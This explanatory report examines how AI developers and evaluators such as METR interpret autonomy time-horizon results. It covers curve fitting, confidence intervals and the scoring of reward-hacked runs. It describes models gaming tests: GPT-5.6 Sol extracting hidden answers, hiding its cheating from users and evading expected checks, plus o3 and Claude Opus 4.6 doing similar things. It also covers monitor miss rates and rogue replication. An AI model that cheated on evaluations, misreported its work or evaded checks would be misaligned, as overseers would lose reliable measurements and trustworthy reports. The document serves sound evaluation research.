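# How AI developers and outside evaluators read the same autonomy test results

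## What is measured, and who reads the results

Autonomy tests measure how much work an AI agent can do without a person's help. An agent here is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands, edit files and see the outcome. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests, as do a few outside organizations. One of their main worries is AI R&D automation, in which AI systems do some or all of the work of AI research and engineering. An agent that can finish long technical projects alone might be able to do that work, and AI progress could then become too fast for people to check. The test results inform published judgments about whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability.

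People can draw very different conclusions from the same test results. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR reports its results as a time horizon, the length of task it predicts a model will complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. One set of runs gave Sol a horizon of about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the runs in which the model had cheated. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

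### From tasks to a curve

It is hard to tell from a percentage score on a benchmark what a model could do for anyone, and scores on different benchmarks cannot be compared. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed ranking tasks by how long they take people and measuring how far up that ranking a model gets. Their easiest tasks, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a trading program by writing custom code for a graphics processor takes eight hours.

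METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced the current suite of 228 tasks. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), 157 are software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems from the HCAST collection, 66 are single-step questions from a programmer's office work that take under a minute, and five are day-long machine-learning research exercises from RE-Bench. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

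METR measures how long a task takes by paying professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do it as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. When METR has no usable human time, a researcher estimates the length instead. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so most of the lengths are estimates for the tasks that matter most for the newest models.

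METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the agent currently attempts each task in six independent runs, each with a limit on time and on the amount of text the model may process. Every run is scored as a success or a failure. For tasks that produce a graded score, METR sets a pass mark at human level. On RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score that people reached after seven to nine hours.

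Before anyone computes a horizon, software flags runs that may involve reward hacking, and people check them. METR calls reward hacking cheating and defines it as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. Sol, for instance, extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer to one task. METR's standard practice is to mark confirmed cases as failures.

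What remains is a table of tasks, each with a human time and a success rate. METR fits a logistic curve to it, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on short tasks towards near-certain failure on long ones:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the length of the task in human time and h is the model's 50% time horizon. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The slope, β, sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, which is why h is the 50% horizon. METR picks the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. It gives each task in a family of n similar tasks a weight of 1/√n, so that twenty variants of one puzzle don't dominate the fit.

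The same curve yields a horizon for any other success rate. For 80%, σ(x) must equal 0.8, so e^(−x) is 1/4 and x is ln 4, about 1.39. Putting that into the formula gives β(log₂ h − log₂ t) = ln 4, and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × 2^(−ln 4/β).

METR writes its version with natural logarithms, as h × (1/4)^(1/β). The curve is identical and only the numerical value of β changes.

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR put its 50% horizon at 162 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 30 minutes. The gap between them is 2.43 halvings, so ln 4/β is 2.43 and β is about 0.57. (β would be 0.82 if task length were in natural logarithms instead of base 2.) Each doubling of a task's length therefore cuts the model's odds of success by a little over 40%. For an eight-hour task, log₂ 162 − log₂ 480 is −1.57, which multiplied by 0.57 gives −0.89, and σ(−0.89) is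 about 0.29. The model should therefore succeed at about 29% of eight-hour tasks and, by the same calculation, about 69% of one-hour tasks.

The same curve gives a 16% chance of success at 20 hours. METR could check this roughly because it also gave the model two software projects that it thought would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. The final model and an earlier checkpoint (a version saved before training finished) made five attempts at each project between them, and all ten failed. If each attempt had an independent 16% chance of success, all ten would fail about one time in six, so the failures are consistent with the curve but are a weak test of it.

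These percentages are less certain than they look. Until March 2026, METR's fitting code contained a penalty term that made every curve slightly too shallow, including the one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. When METR removed the penalty, its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%.

Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, results at one end affect the other. METR took the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. Although this only improved the model's record, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Occasional failures on trivial tasks flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. For the same reason, the 80% horizon is not fully independent of the 50% one, as one of the method's creators wrote in a note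 for METR. Both come from the same fit, so they should not be counted as two separate findings.

### What a horizon does not mean

A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by the time a person needs for it. The most common mistake is to read it as the time an agent can work unattended. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had worked on tasks for more than 24 hours in its internal evaluations. This does not contradict METR's time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, because the 24 hours are the agent's running time. The two times usually differ even for the same task, as METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

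A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon does not mean an even chance on each task of that length. GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's task times also come from people who are new to each task's context, as a new hire or a freelancer would be. When Kwa and colleagues gave real issues from an internal code repository to such contractors and to the code's maintainers, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One bug took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The comparison covers only a handful of issues, so the ratios are imprecise, but if they hold more widely, much "eight-hour" work would take someone who knows the project an hour or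 two. A laboratory's own researchers know their projects, so the curve alone does not show how much a model with a given horizon would help them.

Horizons differ across kinds of work. The creator's note for METR reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an agent to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

### The readers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the GPT, Claude and Gemini models, each have a written safety policy with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards or further assessment. Each company decides for itself whether its own model has reached a threshold, and usually reports the decision in a system card, a document describing the model's safety tests. A conclusion that a model has not reached a threshold is called a rule-out. For example, OpenAI concluded in the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max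 that the model did not reach the level it calls High for AI self-improvement.

METR evaluates models but does not decide whether they go on sale. It assessed whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, or successors over the next six months, could lead to either of two things it considers precursors to an AI takeover. One was AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold. The other was "rogue replication", in which AI systems acquire and keep the resources to run independently of people. METR judged both unlikely.

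The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models for serious risks. It also built Inspect, the open-source software that METR now uses to run its test suite, so the outside evaluators share some of their software.

Outside evaluators depend heavily on developers. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for two weeks in November 2025. On November 12 it learned that a bug might have affected the version it was testing and that it should ideally repeat its runs. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. It also relied on OpenAI's statements that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR disclosed that it had not verified these statements.

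OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text on both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Sol. METR explained that the informal understanding was that they would check only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

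### Disagreeing about the same evidence

Two organizations can publish different numbers for the same model because they tested it differently. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 138 minutes on its old task suite and 214 minutes on its new one, and the difference came mostly from the change in tasks. The scaffold also affects the result. METR estimated a horizon of under an hour for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex, OpenAI's own coding scaffold, and 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's usual scaffold, though the two sets of tasks did not match exactly. If OpenAI had published the first figure and METR the second, this difference between tests would have looked like a dispute between a developer and its evaluator.

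The three figures for Sol, by contrast, all come from one set of runs and differ because those runs were interpreted differently. This report is about disagreements of that kind.

Developers and outside evaluators usually share some of their evidence but not all of it. METR based its view of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on its own runs and on benchmark scores and assurances from OpenAI. OpenAI also had internal evaluations that METR had not run. Both concluded that the model was not dangerous in this respect, but because they shared some evidence, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be. If they had disagreed, differences in what they knew might have explained part of the disagreement.

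Some people suspect that developers go easy on their own models. A developer's reading is lenient if the developer infers less dangerous capability, or less risk, than another reader does from the same evidence. A lower number from a different test doesn't by itself show leniency, so a fair comparison has to start from evidence that both sides had.

Between a finished run and a published verdict, readers can part at several steps:

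1. Someone decides whether a reward-hacked run counts as a success, as a failure or not at all.
2. The horizon comes with a confidence interval, often a wide one, and a reader chooses whether to act on the middle of it or on the upper end.
3. A verdict may cover only the model that was tested, or also the models that the trend suggests will follow it.
4. The reader compares the result with a capability threshold, and developers word their thresholds differently.
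5. Where tests no longer settle the matter, a developer may ask its own staff whether the model could do their jobs, and outsiders then have to judge what the answers are worth.
6. Company data on how much of a laboratory's work AI already does raise a similar problem, since the share of code that a model writes and the speed-up in research are different quantities.

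## Whether a run that broke the rules counts as a success

When a model passes a task by cheating, someone has to decide how to score the run before fitting the curve used to estimate the model's time horizon. That choice changed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon by about an hour. It changed GPT-5.6 Sol's from about a day and a half of human work to nearly seven working weeks.

### How METR finds and re-scores these runs

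METR looks for suspicious runs by using language models to read the transcripts, searching for keywords, and checking manually. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide the scores. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR ran a monitor based on GPT-5 over 385 runs from HCAST and RE-Bench, which contain the longer tasks. The monitor flagged 27 runs, reviewers judged 14 of them to be real reward hacks, and METR re-scored those 14 as failures. METR re-scores a run only if the cheating is unambiguous and made the attempt look successful.

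The human check matters because nearly half of the monitor's flags were false alarms. But reviewers can't correct a run that nobody flagged, so a missed hack still counts as a success and makes the measured horizon too long. The same monitor caught 95% of a set of known reward hacks by other models. That set contains only hacks that someone had already noticed, so the figure may not hold for subtler ones.

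METR had the same problem in 2025 with o3, an earlier OpenAI model. Its June post, which Kokotajlo (2025) shared on the forum LessWrong as *METR's Observations of Reward Hacking in Recent Frontier Models*, reported that an early version of o3 reward hacked in 8 of 1,087 HCAST runs and 39 of 128 RE-Bench runs, including all 21 runs of one RE-Bench task. METR thought the rate might be higher on RE-Bench because agents could read the whole scoring program there, but it added that the RE-Bench tasks may be harder and that the scaffolds differed.

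To see how many reward hacks it was missing, METR checked one set of runs by an older Claude model in two ways. It inspected unusually high scores and used a language model as a monitor. Together the two methods found five reward hacks, but only two were found by both. METR concluded that its counts might be well below the true number.

Some runs are hard to classify even after a close reading. On one task, o3 often tried to read answers as if they had been supplied, but there were none. METR counted this as reward hacking because it looked like a habit learned from cheating in training, but acknowledged that looking for answers that don't exist may not be cheating. Another task allowed only a small set of operations, and models often used forbidden ones. METR couldn't tell whether they were exploiting weak enforcement or had forgotten the rule, and it left the task out of its count. Two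 careful reviewers could therefore count different numbers of failures in the same transcripts.

### What the choice did to three estimates

Re-scoring the 14 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, fewer than 4% of the runs checked, cut METR's estimate by more than a quarter, from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. The upper end of the confidence interval fell from 10 hours to 6.

METR also looked for mistakes that could make the estimate too low. It found seven faulty tasks, which either assumed tools that the agent lacked or had ambiguous instructions. Removing them, with the reward hacks still scored as failures, raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. Removing them and also counting the reward hacks as successes raised it to 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours. METR judged that this still looked "far from concerning", so the scoring rule did not change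 the conclusion for this model.

The evidence on GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, is weaker. METR added the model to its public chart on April 10, 2026, but the two figures in circulation come from an AI-generated news item that relays an observer's post. The item, Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, gives a time horizon of about 5.7 hours if reward hacks count as failures and about 13 hours if they count as successes. It also wrongly describes the time horizon as the time a model can operate by itself, which casts doubt on the rest of the item. If the figures are right, GPT-5.4 ranks above or below Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, depending on the scoring rule.

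METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had evaluated in its standard scaffold. Its estimate was lowest when it scored the reward hacks as failures, higher when it discarded them, and highest when it counted them as successes. The interval around the middle estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, and the highest estimate is far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR calls its measurements unreliable.

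| Model | Reward hacks as failures | Reward hacks discarded | Reward hacks as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 45 min (upper end 6 h) | – | 3 h 48 min (upper end 10 h) |
| GPT-5.4 (second-hand) | about 5.7 h | – | about 13 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 h (5–40 h) | 71 h (13–11,400 h) | over 270 h |

The highest estimate is about 1.4 times the lowest for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 2.3 times for GPT-5.4 and at least 23 times for Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares Sol's gap to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 pounds for the same person in boots, which would make anyone suspect the scale. More cheating probably explains part of the widening gap, but the shape of the curve also contributes.

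### Why a few runs matter so much

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a model's horizon depended only on how often it passed 16-hour tasks, and that its curve had the slope worked out earlier for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, β = 0.57. That slope is fairly typical, as METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average at roughly 0.6. Solving the curve's formula for the horizon gives

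h = t × 2^(ln(p/(1 − p))/β)

where p is the success rate on tasks of length t. A model that passes 40% of its 16-hour runs then has a horizon of about 10 hours. At 60% the horizon is about 26 hours, and at 80% it is about 86.

METR's suite has 228 tasks, and six runs of each make 1,368 runs. Only five of the tasks are 16 hours or longer, and they account for 30 runs, so raising the success rate on them from 40% to 80% takes 12 more passes. In this simplified picture, re-scoring those 12 runs, fewer than 1% of the total, lengthens the time horizon from 10 hours to 86.

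With the same slope, horizons of 11.3, 71 and 270 hours correspond to success rates of about 43%, 77% and 91% on 16-hour tasks. The success rate roughly doubles when the horizon grows about 24-fold.

Each additional pass lengthens the horizon more as a model gets closer to passing every run. One more pass lengthens it by about 18% if the model passes 15 of the 30 runs, and by about 71% if it passes 27.

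METR's real fit uses every task, gives less weight to families of similar tasks and lets the slope vary, so these percentages are not estimates of how often Sol passed. But they show why the horizon is so sensitive once a model passes most of the suite. METR had little data even before models reached the top of the range. Its older suite had only 14 samples between one and four hours, according to the LessWrong post *how to game the metr plot*. The leading models of 2025, including GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had horizons in that range.

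### What each rule assumes

Suppose that on some task a model has s honest successes, f honest failures and c reward-hacked runs. Nobody knows how those c runs would have gone if cheating had been impossible. If q is the chance that the model would have succeeded honestly in them, the best estimate of its success rate is

(s + qc)/(s + f + c).

Each scoring rule assumes a value for q, the share of reward-hacked runs in which the model would have succeeded without cheating. Scoring those runs as failures sets q to 0, and scoring them as successes sets it to 1. Discarding them sets q to s/(s + f), the model's success rate in its honest runs, where s is the number of successes and f is the number of failures.

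A model that attempts a task six times might have two honest successes, one honest failure and three reward hacks. Its success rate is 33% if the hacks count as failures, 67% if they are discarded and 83% if they count as successes. If the model cheats in all six runs, the three rates are 0%, undefined and 100%. METR reports that discarding Sol's reward-hacked runs left no data for several informative long tasks, so Sol must have cheated in every run on those tasks.

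The main argument for scoring runs that broke the rules as failures is that the model didn't do the task. If a task takes 16 hours of honest work, it makes little sense to credit a model with 16 hours for taking a shortcut. The people METR timed also had the chance to cheat, and they earned money for better scores. Yet according to METR's 2025 post, as shared by Kokotajlo, METR knew of only one case of a person cheating the way the models do, though a few had started their clocks late.

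A reward hack usually produces nothing useful outside the test. In the same post, METR observed that programs written this way typically fail in obvious ways. A laboratory that needed faster code would gain nothing from code that only improved the timer's reading.

Some evidence also suggests that q is low, because models seem to cheat when honest work is going badly. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have completed them. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly concludes that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck or when an easier path is blocked.

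If runs that break the rules count as failures, a model that takes a prohibited shortcut in every run scores 0%, even though those runs don't show whether it could succeed without one. The score also mixes ability with conduct. If OpenAI trained a successor to stop cheating and changed nothing else, its measured time horizon might rise sharply even though it had learned no new engineering skills.

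The case for counting reward hacks as successes is about risk, and few people would defend it as a way to describe what a model can usefully do. Someone deciding whether a model might be dangerous wants an upper bound on its ability, because wrongly clearing a dangerous model could do far more harm than wrongly holding back a safe one. If a model stays below the level of concern even when every reward hack counts as a success, nobody has to settle how those runs should have been scored. METR counted them this way for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the model still stayed below the level of concern.

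Defeating a test can also take skill. METR describes Sol using exploits to uncover information about hidden tests. An agent that can do that has shown some ability to find and use weaknesses in software. This is relevant to whether people could keep it under control, even if it is little evidence of whether the agent could do research.

However, this approach doesn't work for Sol, because a bound of more than 270 hours is so far beyond METR's longest tasks that it rules out almost nothing. The bound isn't strict either, because a capable model can also fail without cheating, for instance when a task is broken. For this reason, METR removed the seven faulty tasks when it calculated its most generous figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

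Excluding runs that broke the rules can bias the result, even though it passes no judgment on them, because models don't cheat at random. If Sol cheated mostly when it was about to fail, exclusion removes likely failures and makes Sol look more capable than it is. Exclusion also removes the most data on long tasks, where METR has the least. Under this rule, the upper end of Sol's interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The curve that produces this figure is poorly constrained because there is too little data on long tasks, so it would be a mistake to treat the figure as a serious possibility for Sol.

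**Running the tasks again.** The obvious remedy is to tell the model more clearly not to cheat and repeat the runs. METR tried a small version of this with o3, on the task where it had cheated every time. As the post shared by Kokotajlo reports, METR ran each of five prompts 20 times and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to reward hack:

| Addition to the prompt | Share of responses planning a reward hack |
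|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs per prompt, the difference between 80% and 70% is two runs, so the table gives no good evidence that any wording helped. It covers one model, which is now old, and one task, which METR chose because o3 cheated on it so much. METR still believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often models cheat. With a clear prohibition, evaluators could at least tell whether the model had broken a rule or misread one.

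Repairing the tests may do more. Rogero finds general agreement that making test environments harder to exploit reduces reward hacking, although agents often look for another exploit when one is blocked. Repairs also take time. According to METR, one evaluation usually needs at least one to two weeks, and a developer may give an outside evaluator little more than that before release. Other models on the same chart would also have to take the repaired test for their scores to remain comparable.

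How METR repeated the runs would also matter. If it reran each task until the model didn't cheat, it would fill the gaps in the data but keep the bias from excluding cheating runs, because it would still be selecting runs in which the model chose to work honestly. New runs would reduce that bias only if they got the model to work honestly when it would otherwise have cheated.

None of the four options is best for every purpose. Counting runs that broke the rules as failures is the right default for describing what a model can be relied on to do, but counting them as successes is a better test of a claim that the model is safe. The choice hardly matters when both methods lead to the same verdict, as they did for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If the verdicts differ, evaluators need other evidence to support one, which is why METR turned to other benchmark scores and the long-term trend for Sol.

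METR's standard rule, which scores reward hacks as failures, gave the lowest estimate for all three models, but it won't always do so. It always gives the lowest success rate on a single task, but counting hacks as successes can add passes on short tasks, which can make the curve steeper and shorten the 50% horizon, as METR's experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 showed. Where cheating is concentrated on long tasks, though, the standard rule will normally give the lowest estimate, which makes it the most lenient rule in the sense of inferring the least capability from the same runs. Because it is the outside evaluator's own rule, a developer that adopts it is not reading the runs more leniently than METR does.

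### How developers score and report such runs

OpenAI applies much the same rule in its own research tests. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes PostTrainBench Lite, in which an agent has five hours and one graphics processor to improve a small language model. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting model, and 1 means the result matches or beats a reference version. A language model checks each trial for invalid strategies, such as training on the test questions, and gives a 0 to any trial it classifies as cheating. In another test, KernelGen 1P, agents write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware, and OpenAI does not count invalid shortcuts, such as faking the benchmark result, as success.

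OpenAI describes an AI judge but mentions no human review of its decisions, a difference from METR's procedure that could matter. When METR reviewed its own monitor's 27 flags for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it threw out 13. OpenAI's judge is a different system and may be more accurate, but every honest trial it wrongly scores as 0 makes the model look less capable. OpenAI also doesn't state how many trials the judge rejected, so outsiders can't recalculate the score under another rule, as they can for Sol with METR's three figures.

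The failure rule is harder to defend in a cybersecurity test from the same card. In ExploitGym, an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and it gets credit only if an AI judge confirms that it used the intended flaw and not an unrelated bug or shortcut. That makes sense for measuring skill with a particular flaw, but it also fails agents that break in another way, and someone worried about cyberattacks would want to know how often that happened. OpenAI attaches no capability threshold to this test and reports it only to compare models, so the rule doesn't directly decide a verdict.

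The system card also includes the UK AI Security Institute's findings on cheating. In the Institute's cybersecurity tests, Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples, against 15% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. This result and METR's finding that Sol cheated more than any public model it had evaluated could both be true. METR may never have compared Sol with GPT-5.5, which it lists among the models for which it has no published time horizon. The tasks are also different, and a model's rate of cheating on one set is a poor guide to its rate on another.

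The Institute also gave Sol machine-learning tasks with instructions to aim for impossibly good scores, to see how it would respond to an incentive to cheat. Sol often called its strategy cheating in its private reasoning but played this down or left it out when it described the solution to the user. It sometimes appeared to take more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid checks that it expected. A reviewer who saw only the final answers would therefore miss cases that a reviewer who also saw the reasoning could catch. OpenAI had given METR access to Sol's raw reasoning, which makes METR's count for Sol more trustworthy.

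Anthropic's models have cheated on tests, as OpenAI's have. Rogero reports METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of MirrorCode, a test in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. He also reports that Anthropic disclosed in March 2026 that, during BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answers. Anthropic documented two successful attempts to recover them and sixteen failed ones.

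Those counts let outsiders judge how much the cheating could have affected the result. They also raise the question of how to score a run in which a model tries to cheat, fails and then solves the problem honestly. None of the scoring rules quite settles this. METR re-scores only runs in which cheating produced the apparent success, so it would still count such a run as a success. A stricter evaluator might fail it, and one that discarded every run with a cheating attempt would lose an honest result. BrowseComp doesn't test AI research, so Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of its openness about cheating than of how it scores research tests.

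OpenAI's system card describes METR's result for Sol accurately but incompletely. It explains that the measurement depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, that Sol had an unusually high rate of detected cheating, and that METR did not consider the result robust. The card links to METR's statement but gives none of the three estimates, which included about 11 hours under one treatment of the runs and more than 270 hours under another.

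Leaving METR's figures out of the system card is defensible. METR itself had declined to stand behind any of them, and people tend to drop the caveats when they repeat a figure from a system card. OpenAI also omitted the low estimate, which would have been the convenient one to quote. Still, the size of the gap between the figures is the most informative part of the result, because it shows that the test could no longer bound Sol's ability. The phrase "not robust" conveys this only weakly. OpenAI could have printed all three figures with METR's warning in one more sentence.

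OpenAI added that the behavior may reflect "improved instruction following" and training meant to make the model more persistent. Improved instruction following is an odd explanation, because METR's definition of cheating includes using strategies that the task disallows. Persistence is more plausible, and OpenAI cites internal experiments in which Sol's greater persistence caused most of an increase in misaligned behavior.

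If persistence is the cause, the accuracy of METR's 11.3-hour figure depends on when Sol started to cheat. If Sol cheated only after getting stuck in an honest attempt, it had in effect already failed the task, and the figure would be close to the truth. If persistence led Sol to take shortcuts on tasks it could have done properly, the figure is too low. The transcripts could help separate these cases by showing whether an honest attempt came first, but METR's published statement on Sol doesn't break the runs down that way.

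## How wide margins of error are read

A time horizon is an estimate from a limited set of tasks, even if everyone agrees on how to score every run. In December 2025, METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, or from about a quarter of a working day to two and a half working days. Someone judging whether the model could do AI research might cite either end of that range, or the central estimate, and correctly attribute the figure to METR.

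### How METR computes the interval

METR can't easily write a second suite of 228 tasks to see whether it would give the same answer. It imitates that experiment with a hierarchical bootstrap, which redraws the existing data at random on three levels. The tasks belong to about 80 families, each with between one and 20 similar tasks. For each model, METR does the following:

1. It draws families at random, as many as the suite has, putting each one back after drawing it. Some families come up two or three times and others not at all.
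2. Within each drawn family, it draws tasks in the same way.
3. For each drawn task, it draws from the model's attempts in the same way.
4. It recomputes the family weights, fits the logistic curve to the redrawn data and records the 50% horizon.
5. It repeats all this many times (10,000 in the original paper by Kwa and colleagues) and discards the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the horizons. The range that remains is the interval.

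With 80 families, any given family is missing from about 37% of the redraws, since (1 − 1/80)^80 is about 0.37. These omissions matter most where tasks are scarce. Suppose the five tasks of 16 hours or more came from five separate one-task families. A redraw would contain five such tasks on average, but about 12% of redraws would contain two or fewer, leaving very little data to constrain the curve at the long end.

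The interval therefore shows how far the estimate might have moved if METR had written different tasks of the same kind. It is much wider than the variation from running the same tasks again. For Opus 4.5, the top of the interval is 11 times the bottom. When METR changed its testing software and ran Opus 4.5 on the same tasks in both systems, the two estimates were 289 and 270 minutes, a difference of 7%. The largest difference among the five models it compared this way was about 50%, for the much weaker GPT-4o, and some of that came from the software.

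One of the method's creators wrote in the note for METR that they had "no idea" whether the model's true time horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

### Opus 4.5, measured twice

The 11-fold uncertainty about one model is as large as the progress that leading models make in about one to two years. An 11-fold span is about 3.5 doublings (log₂(1,225/109)). That many doublings take about 10 months at a doubling time of 89 days, METR's figure for models since 2024, and nearly 23 months at 196 days, its figure for the whole period since 2019.

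The interval also reaches much further up than down. Part of this is an effect of counting in hours, since halving and doubling a horizon are equal steps on METR's logarithmic scale but unequal numbers of hours. Dividing each end by the estimate removes that effect:

| Model | Estimate | 95% interval | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, old suite | 138 min | 68–281 min | 2.0 times lower | 2.0 times higher |
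| Claude Opus 4.5, old suite | 289 min | 110–1,268 min | 2.6 times lower | 4.4 times higher |
| Claude Opus 4.5, new suite | 320 min | 170–729 min | 1.9 times lower | 2.3 times higher |

(The old-suite interval for Opus 4.5 differs slightly from the one METR first announced, probably because its ends depend on random draws.)

The confidence interval is roughly symmetrical for GPT-5, but for Opus 4.5 on the same suite it extends further above the estimate than below it, because Opus 4.5 was closer to the limit of what the suite could measure. If a resample of the tasks happens to leave out the long ones that Opus 4.5 failed, few failures remain to bring the fitted curve below 50%, and the estimated horizon can exceed the length of the longest task. A resample with extra hard tasks can't shorten the horizon as much, because Opus 4.5 passes many medium-length tasks, which keep the curve high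 at those lengths.

METR's re-measurement of Opus 4.5 supports the explanation that the upper end of the first interval was high mostly because the suite had too few long tasks. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Its estimate for the same model rose by only 11%, but the upper end of the interval fell from about 21 hours to about 12. The new interval spans 2.1 doublings, or about six months of progress at the faster rate and 13 or 14 months at the slower one.

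When METR published the first estimate, it said it did not think the upper end reflected the model's actual ability, and that it would be surprised if further work showed a horizon above 20 hours. It based this view on its experience of using the model and on other benchmarks. METR, an outside evaluator, was discounting the most alarming part of its own result, which would probably have drawn complaints if a developer had done it. The later measurement matched METR's expectation, but it isn't an independent check because the two test suites share many tasks.

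### When two intervals overlap

On the old suite, the intervals for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 overlap between 110 and 281 minutes. This overlap makes the comparison between the two models look less certain than it is, because both took the same tasks. If METR chose tasks that are unusually easy for their length, both horizons are too long, but the gap between them is roughly right. Kwa and colleagues found that the errors were highly correlated between models for this reason, and they trusted the slope of the trend more than the horizon of any one model.

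A rough calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose that each model's interval reaches a factor of two either way and that the errors have a correlation of ρ. The smallest ratio between two estimates that counts as a real difference at the 95% level is then

2^√(2(1 − ρ)).

If the errors in two models' estimates are independent (ρ = 0), one model's horizon has to be about 2.7 times the other's for the difference to count as real. Kwa and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.73 between the tasks that different models complete. This differs from the correlation between errors, partly because all models do worse on longer tasks, but if ρ were also 0.73, the required ratio would fall to about 1.7. Allowing for Opus 4.5's wider interval raises it to about 1.9. Opus 4.5's estimate was 2.1 times GPT-5's, so the difference would barely count as real, even though the intervals overlap.

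Overlapping intervals don't establish that a new model is "within the margin of error" of one the developer has already cleared. This matters for safety verdicts because a developer could argue that they do. Small differences are still meaningless, and the creator's note for METR warns against caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

However, shared errors still make each model's absolute horizon inaccurate. If the tasks are easier or harder than real research work of the same length, every model's horizon is wrong in the same direction, and comparing models can't reveal the error.

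### Errors outside the interval

The bootstrap redraws tasks and runs but takes everything else as given, including the human times, the shape of the curve, the soundness of each task and how METR ran the model. In a March 2026 study of how much some of these choices matter, METR concluded that the choice of tasks, which the interval does cover, is still the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. Most of the alternatives METR tried lowered the newest models' 50% horizons but generally left them within the interval.

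The bootstrap treats each task's length in human time as exact. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. These errors can bias a horizon estimate as well as make it less precise. The tasks with the longest recorded times tend to be ones whose times are too long by chance, so a model that passes them gets too much credit.

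METR tried two corrections. Capping every task at eight hours shortened recent models' horizons by 10–15%. The other correction, SIMEX, adds increasing amounts of artificial noise to the task lengths, measures how the horizon grows, and extrapolates back to estimate the horizon without noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, it gave 7 hours 38 minutes instead of 12 hours. METR put little weight on the exact figure, because extrapolating to zero noise is speculative, and it couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from nothing to 60% for the leading models.

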